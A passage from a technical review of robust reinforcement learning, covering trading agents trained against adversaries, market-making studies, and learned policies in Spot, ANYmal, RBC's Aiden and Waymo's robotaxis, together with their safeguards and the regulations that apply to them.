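Suppose the agent has just bought, and it values the five prices from 98 to 102 at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The ordinary average is 10. The symmetric set lowers it to 9.6, and the elliptic set with $\beta=0.3$ lowers it to 9.9. If the agent still needs to buy, the values run from 12 down to 8 instead. The symmetric set again gives 9.6, but the elliptic set gives 9.75, so the agent using the elliptic set is more cautious about the price change its own order would cause.

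Ma and Huang derive formulas for $u^*$, which saves a numerical search at every step. However, the formula for this type of set overshoots the limit of 0.3. For the agent that has just bought, it gives a change whose distances from the pins add up to 0.35.

The elliptic set in this example is also smaller than the symmetric one. Ma and Huang argue that a smaller set is less likely to contain needlessly pessimistic cases, so an elliptic agent could do better just because it is less cautious overall.

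### Three assets over six months

Ma and Huang trained agents on minute-by-minute data from May 2021 to May 2022 for Meta, Microsoft and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They tested the agents on data from 9 June to 9 December 2022, adding simulated price impact calculated from a reconstructed order book, as in the Amazon example. They also tested a momentum strategy, a hand-written rule that bets on recent price moves continuing.

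| Asset | Strategy | Annualised return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Momentum | −7.3% | −0.95 | 4.2% |
| Meta | Ordinary | 44.8% | 1.74 | 11.3% |
| Meta | Symmetric robust | −5.7% | −0.28 | 13.4% |
| Meta | Elliptic robust | 90.8% | 2.48 | 9.9% |
| Microsoft | Momentum | 10.6% | 1.10 | 5.3% |
| Microsoft | Ordinary | −23.5% | −1.75 | 16.9% |
| Microsoft | Symmetric robust | −15.1% | −0.82 | 11.2% |
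| Microsoft | Elliptic robust | 24.4% | 1.20 | 10.1% |
| SPY | Momentum | 15.2% | 1.69 | 3.2% |
| SPY | Ordinary | −15.5% | −1.64 | 11.9% |
| SPY | Symmetric robust | 1.1% | 0.17 | 6.4% |
| SPY | Elliptic robust | 19.4% | 1.60 | 5.8% |

The elliptic agent had the highest return on all three assets, although annualising exaggerates the differences. Its annualised return of 90.8% on Meta was a gain of 38% in six months. On SPY, the momentum strategy had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio, although Ma and Huang write that the elliptic agent's was always the highest. On Meta, the symmetric agent had the deepest drawdown, not the ordinary agent as they write.

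That drawdown also casts doubt on the paper's explanation that the symmetric agent had poor returns because implausible worst cases made it too cautious. An agent that was merely too cautious would have had a small drawdown as well as a small return.

The published settings raise a bigger doubt, because they list a set size of 0.0001 for both robust agents. For the symmetric agent, the worst case can lower the value estimate at each step by at most 0.005% of the difference in value between the best and worst prices. Over the roughly 100 steps that matter at a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to at most 0.5% of that difference. Such a small change seems unlikely to turn a return of 44.8% into −5.7%. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier explanation. Ma and Huang give no error bars on the grounds that the test has no randomness, but training does, and they do not report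 the spread across repeated runs.

It is also unclear what the elliptic agent trained against. The listed shift for a purchase does not sum to zero, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 would leave the set empty unless its two foci were almost in the same place.

Three assets over the same six months are a small sample, particularly as SPY holds Meta and Microsoft shares. The final values imply that each account started with about $100,000. Orders of that size barely move the price of such heavily traded assets, so the returns probably depend more on whether the trades were good bets than on market impact.

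### The same agents with more money

A second experiment isolates impact better. The agents divided their money among five funds, which held American shares, foreign shares, US government bonds, property and gold. Ma and Huang ran each agent with and without simulated impact, then repeated the test with larger accounts. They measured

$$\text{gap}=\frac{|\text{final value with impact}-\text{final value without impact}|}{\text{initial cash}}$$

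The ordinary agent's gap rose sharply with account size. The elliptic agent's gap stayed small, even with about $200 million, and its returns were higher.

The unseen change here is how the price responds to larger orders. Both runs use the same price history, so the gap does not measure how well an agent copes with a new kind of market. An agent can also keep its gap small by rarely trading. The elliptic agent's higher returns show that it did not simply hold cash, but it may have bought a good mix of funds and left it alone. The comparison did not include a symmetric agent, so the result doesn't show that the shape of the set mattered.

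The simulated impact is least reliable for the largest accounts. Ma and Huang warn that a very large order often prompts other institutions to trade in the same direction, which moves the price further than their simulation allows. Their simulation also appears to change only the price the agent pays, not later prices, which would leave out lasting impact. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) notes that historical data do not capture how an agent's trades change market conditions.

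### Earlier agents trained against an adversary

Researchers had already trained trading agents against learned adversaries, starting with agents that act as market makers. A market maker continually offers to buy slightly below the market price and to sell slightly above it, and earns the difference. Its main risk is holding shares when the price falls, or owing them when it rises.

*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) uses a simple simulated market in which trades on each side arrive at a rate of $Ae^{-k\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance of the market maker's offer from the market price. With the standard values of $A=140$ and $k=1.5$, offers 0.67 away bring about 52 trades on each side in a full run, for a total profit of about 69. Offers 0.3 away bring 89 trades on each side but a profit of only 54.

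They trained some makers in this fixed market and others in markets with random settings. A third group faced an adversary that could change $A$, $k$ and the drift, which is the price's tendency to rise or fall. An adversary that controlled only the drift learned to push the price down when the maker held shares and up when the maker owed them. The table shows results in the fixed market, and the ratio is average wealth divided by its standard deviation.

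| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Fixed market, small penalty for open positions | 66.1 | 7.4 | 8.94 |
| Random markets | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls drift | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls $A$ | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |

Training against the full adversary lowered average wealth by 3% and its standard deviation by 44%. A small penalty for open positions achieved most of this without an adversary. An adversary that controlled only $A$ did not help because it only reduced the number of trades, and the market maker learned nothing from that about the risk of holding shares.

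When Spooner and Savani moved the market makers to random markets, the variance of final wealth rose by 98% for those trained in the fixed market and by 86% for those trained in random ones. They report that adversarially trained makers did better than both, but give no figures. The random markets used the same ranges as the adversary, so these tests were in-distribution.

Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, tested a different kind of disturbance on agents trading one stock in a replayed market. When the adversary from training joined the test, the adversarially trained agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for a similar agent trained without an adversary. When traders who placed random orders joined instead, the ratios were 1.07 and 0.95. The advantage was much smaller against this unfamiliar disturbance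 and, without a measure of spread, could be due to chance.

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, added price impact and orders that arrive in clusters to the earlier market-making problem. They compared market makers in 19 markets by the average of the worst 10% of runs. The older adversarial method, whose adversary controlled only drift, $A$ and $k$, beat training in random markets in just nine of the 19. Yang and Xu attribute its defeats mainly to clustered orders, strong drift combined with frequent trading, and changes in the supply of orders.

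The direction of the drift explains the results more simply. The older method won in all six markets with rising prices and lost in all five with falling prices. Market makers trained in random markets ended up owing about 1.5 shares on average, so they gained from falls and lost from rises. Those trained by the older method owed only about 0.5. The first three columns of figures below show average wealth in markets that differ only in drift, and the last shows the lowest of the 19 worst-10% averages.

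| Training | Falling price | No drift | Rising price | Lowest worst-10% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 20.1 | 15.0 | 9.8 | −5.1 |
| Random markets | 27.3 | 20.9 | 15.3 | −1.8 |
| Older adversarial method | 22.2 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| New adversarial method | 27.9 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 7.1 |

The older method ended with somewhat less wealth in easy markets and did better in the hardest one, as robust training should. There is also some evidence that this robustness transfers to price impact. Among the eight markets without drift, the method did better in all three with price impact and worse in the other five, even though its adversary never controlled impact and the random training markets did include it. This may be because impact, like an adverse drift, makes holding a position less profitable for a market maker, because the price falls just after the maker buys.

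The new method also lets the adversary control impact and clustering, and adds a memory network that reads the market maker's last 40 positions. It beat the older method in all 19 markets and random training in 18. But Yang and Xu changed the adversary and the network together and did not test the memory network with random training, so the adversary may have contributed little to the improvement.

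All of these makers were also far from the best possible. In the same market without drift, Spooner and Savani's makers earned about 65, compared with 27 for the new method. The maker trained in that fixed market did worst there, though it should have done best. Its training was probably too short, at 800,000 steps compared with a million runs of up to 200 steps each in the 2020 study. The memory network may also have learned faster.

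## Learned policies in commercial use and the safeguards around them

The agents in those trading experiments never placed a real order, but reinforcement learning controls parts of some commercial products, including walking robots, a bank's trading service and a robotaxi. Their makers publish far less than academic researchers do about failures in unfamiliar conditions, though some describe the software that surrounds the learned policy.

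### Walking robots

Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. Its older walking software used model predictive control, which predicts the robot's next movements with a physical model and chooses the best plan. The software compared dozens of these plans, each with a different sequence of steps, in under a millisecond, and a scoring system picked one. In March 2024, Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* described a new version in which a learned policy handles the part of the stepping strategy that is hard to program. The learned policy never controls the robot alone, because a single model-based controller does the rest.

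Boston Dynamics trains the policy with a form of domain randomisation. It runs over a million simulations with random stair sizes, ground roughness and friction, and rewards the policy for following commands without falling or bumping into things. Before a release, its engineers make the simulated floor more and more slippery to find the policy's limit. They also check that performance has not dropped in hundreds of situations that the existing software handles well. The policy then runs on an internal fleet of robots that together operate for more than 2,000 hours a week.

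When a robot falls, engineers add the fall to the training or test scenarios if they can reproduce it in simulation. Falls that the simulator cannot reproduce, perhaps including some on soft foam, are left out, and many of the most unfamiliar falls may be among them.

Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery or irregular surfaces, but gives no fall rate for the new software. Its only figure, an average of hundreds of hours between falls, is for the older controller. The company must have better numbers, because if Spot fell once every 300 hours with the older controller, the internal fleet would have recorded about seven falls a week, enough to confirm a halving of the rate within about a month. Boston Dynamics also doesn't say how often it retrains the policy.

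In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), research policies ran the robot at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the standard controller's top speed, and coped with slippery surfaces. These policies have not been through years of work at customers' sites, so it is not known how much slower a product would have to be to work reliably.

ANYbotics sells its ANYmal robot with a learned walking controller called Trekker. According to the company's *Superior Robot Mobility*, it trains the controller in simulation, tests the best version on a physical robot and then sends it to the whole fleet as an update. ANYbotics' *The magic behind Trekker* adds that the controller crosses "previously unseen complex and slippery terrain with ease". Neither description gives success rates to support this claim of zero-shot generalisation. They also omit the retraining schedule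 and what happens if the learned controller fails. In Lee and colleagues' work, ANYmal walked through mud and snow using a research controller, so the results support the general approach more than Trekker itself.

### Trade execution at Royal Bank of Canada

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) launched its trading system Aiden in October 2020 (Markets Media, *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020) and later brought it to the UK and Europe. A customer tells the bank how many shares to buy or sell and by when. Aiden determines how to spread the order over that period, but cannot change the asset, the amount or the deadline.

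*Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, from RBC's research institute, RBC Borealis, describes a policy that chooses only how aggressively to trade. Its choices range from trading immediately at the best available price to waiting or withdrawing existing orders. A separate system converts the chosen level of aggressiveness into orders with a fixed price limit.

One version of Aiden is rewarded for matching or beating the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by size. If the market trades 600 shares at $10.00 and 400 at $10.10, this average is $10.04, and an agent that bought at $10.05 paid a cent too much per share. When the whole market falls, the average falls too, so Aiden doesn't have to predict the market's direction. This probably leaves it less exposed to a change in market behaviour than the portfolio agents in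 Lu, Sester and Zhang's study, although an unexpected surge in trading could still cause it to mistime its trades.

Hilton, an RBC executive, writes in *RBC's Aiden VWAP* that Aiden has discretion "within guardrails", but does not list them or explain when a person would step in. Hilton also writes that Aiden learns both during and after a trade. This could mean that the network's weights change while it trades, or only that it stores recent events and responds to them, as an adaptive policy does. RBC Borealis describes a memory of this kind, and training in a simulated market built from past data, but gives no retraining schedule.

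Hilton says Aiden keeps up its performance in volatile markets but gives no figures, and neither does RBC Borealis' product description, *About Aiden*. RBC Borealis has tested robustness in its research. It summarises Gao and colleagues' experiments with adversarially trained agents but does not connect them to Aiden.

### Waymo's 2022 study

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so its safeguards matter more than those of the other products. An early sign of its interest in reinforcement learning came from Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study by Waymo and Google researchers. They argued that imitation works well where recordings of human driving are plentiful and badly where they are rare, so they combined it with a reward:

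$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second term raises the probability of the actions that human drivers took in the recordings $\mathcal D$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward $R$ covers only safety, penalising the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. In situations with few recordings, the reward has most of the influence.

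The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second scenes. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely Waymo's planner was to have a collision or near miss. The table shows the share of scenes in which each policy crashed or left the road after being trained on the hardest tenth. Simple imitation trains a policy only to copy recorded actions, while closed-loop imitation trains it in simulation.

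| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation in the hardest scenes. Over all scenes, it covered less distance and failed slightly more often, though the difference in failure rate is within the spread between training runs. This is the familiar loss of nominal performance, but much of it may be due to the reward, which did not include progress. When Lu, Fu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the policy drove clearly further without becoming much less safe.

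These results show robustness in rare scenes more than generalisation to new ones, because the training also used difficult scenes from the same city. The surrounding traffic was also replayed from recordings. In 15 of the 40 failures that the researchers reviewed for the combined policy, a replayed road user hit the car after it had left its recorded path. Closed-loop imitation had six such cases.

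### How Waymo trains and checks its driver now

By December 2025, reinforcement learning was a regular part of Waymo's training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the first, the driving policy practises in simulation and is rewarded or penalised for its actions. In the second, a model called the Critic searches records of real driving for poor decisions, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. The company tests each new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety review.

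On the road, the learned model proposes a path, and a separate layer of software checks it against physical limits and traffic laws. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is meant to stop the car from following a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The hybrid planner tested in BehaviorBench reversed this order and used rules first.

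Waymo's checking layer also uses AI, so unfamiliar conditions could cause errors in both the driving system and the layer. The company calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description the model that generates the paths also produces signals for checking them. If, for example, one proposed path in 100,000 is dangerous and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100, the car follows a dangerous path once in ten million, provided the two errors are unrelated. If both errors always come from misreading the same object, the rate is one in 100,000, the same as without the layer. Waymo does not give either error rate in these accounts.

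Waymo also uses a vision-language model, which combines images with general knowledge, for unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, this model can suggest another route. GRAM and FineFT became more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, whereas this model is meant to identify what is happening. The model is too slow to control the car directly.

Waymo (2026) also introduced a simulator that generates camera and laser data for training on rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. This widens the range of events covered in training, but only to those that someone has thought of or that the simulator happens to produce. The 2025 and 2026 accounts report neither results for cities, weather or events that Waymo deliberately left out of training, nor how often remote staff help a car.

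### What the rules require when conditions change

Trading rules deal mainly with orders that could disrupt a market. The EU's 2017 technical standards for trading firms, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require a firm to test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, and to ensure that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also limit the price, value and number of its orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors. It does not explicitly require brokers to be able to cancel all outstanding orders in an emergency, and it does not require testing of the algorithm that generates the orders.

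EU supervisors have applied their rules on algorithmic trading unevenly. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority published a briefing for national regulators that covers order limits, testing, governance and outsourcing, and touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the briefing is not binding, but advises firms to treat it as a statement of supervisors' expectations.

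Such order limits would stop a policy that suddenly sent enormous orders. But a policy that traded badly in an unfamiliar market could stay within all of them if its orders were of normal size and price. The limits are not designed to prevent the resulting loss, which the customer would bear.

Rules for automated vehicles require more evidence about the system itself. Much of that evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the new UN rules rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management for the system's whole life. It also reports that their test environments, including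 simulators, must meet strict credibility standards, a requirement that directly addresses the sim-to-real gap.

The rules are not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft regulation on vehicle approval. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a companion regulation, under a treaty that includes the US, depends on each country's own rule-making. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out the EU's own approval procedures for fully automated vehicles.

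China has gone further towards a binding national standard. Its rules apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. If a car relies on a person to take over when asked and that person fails to respond, the system must bring the car to a safer state by itself. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was still planning guidance in October 2026. Its outline includes possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

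Approved operating conditions resemble a training range, but they are much coarser. Approval might cover a particular city in daylight and light rain. A policy could still encounter something there that was absent from its training, such as a new type of delivery vehicle, and the approved conditions would not require it to stop. The manufacturer then depends on the policy's ability to generalise, the onboard checks and its own monitoring afterwards.

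### What fleet figures can show

Waymo has far more real-world data than any of the academic studies. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, compares its cars with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. Over more than 170 million miles through 2025, the cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity. This is strong evidence that the service as a whole is safer than average human driving where it operates, but much weaker evidence about the learned policy.

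A good safeguard can hide a fragile policy. Suppose policy A proposes ten dangerous paths per million miles and the checking layer stops nine of them, while policy B proposes two and a weaker layer stops one. Both cars follow one dangerous path per million miles, although A proposes five times as many. Sensors, maps and the choice of where to operate also affect the crash rate.

A fleet's average crash rate is also a poor measure of safety in rare conditions. If 0.1% of miles involve unfamiliar conditions and the crash rate there is 20 times the ordinary rate, the overall rate is only 1.9% higher than the ordinary rate. Even if the policy's crash rate in those conditions doubled, the published average would barely change.

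The policy also changes over time. Waymo's total covers many software versions, and the company trains later versions on situations that earlier ones handled badly. A condition that was out-of-distribution one year may be in the training data the next. The total therefore reflects both how well the company finds and fixes weaknesses and how well each version copes with new conditions, and it cannot be used to separate the two.

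Waymo could measure the policy's own robustness by freezing one version and comparing how often the checking layer rejects its paths in a familiar city and in a new one. It would also need an independent review of the paths the layer accepted, since a low rejection rate could mean that the policy drove well or that the layer missed the policy's mistakes. Running the same version in simulation with the layer switched off would help distinguish these two explanations, as far as the simulator can reproduce the new city.
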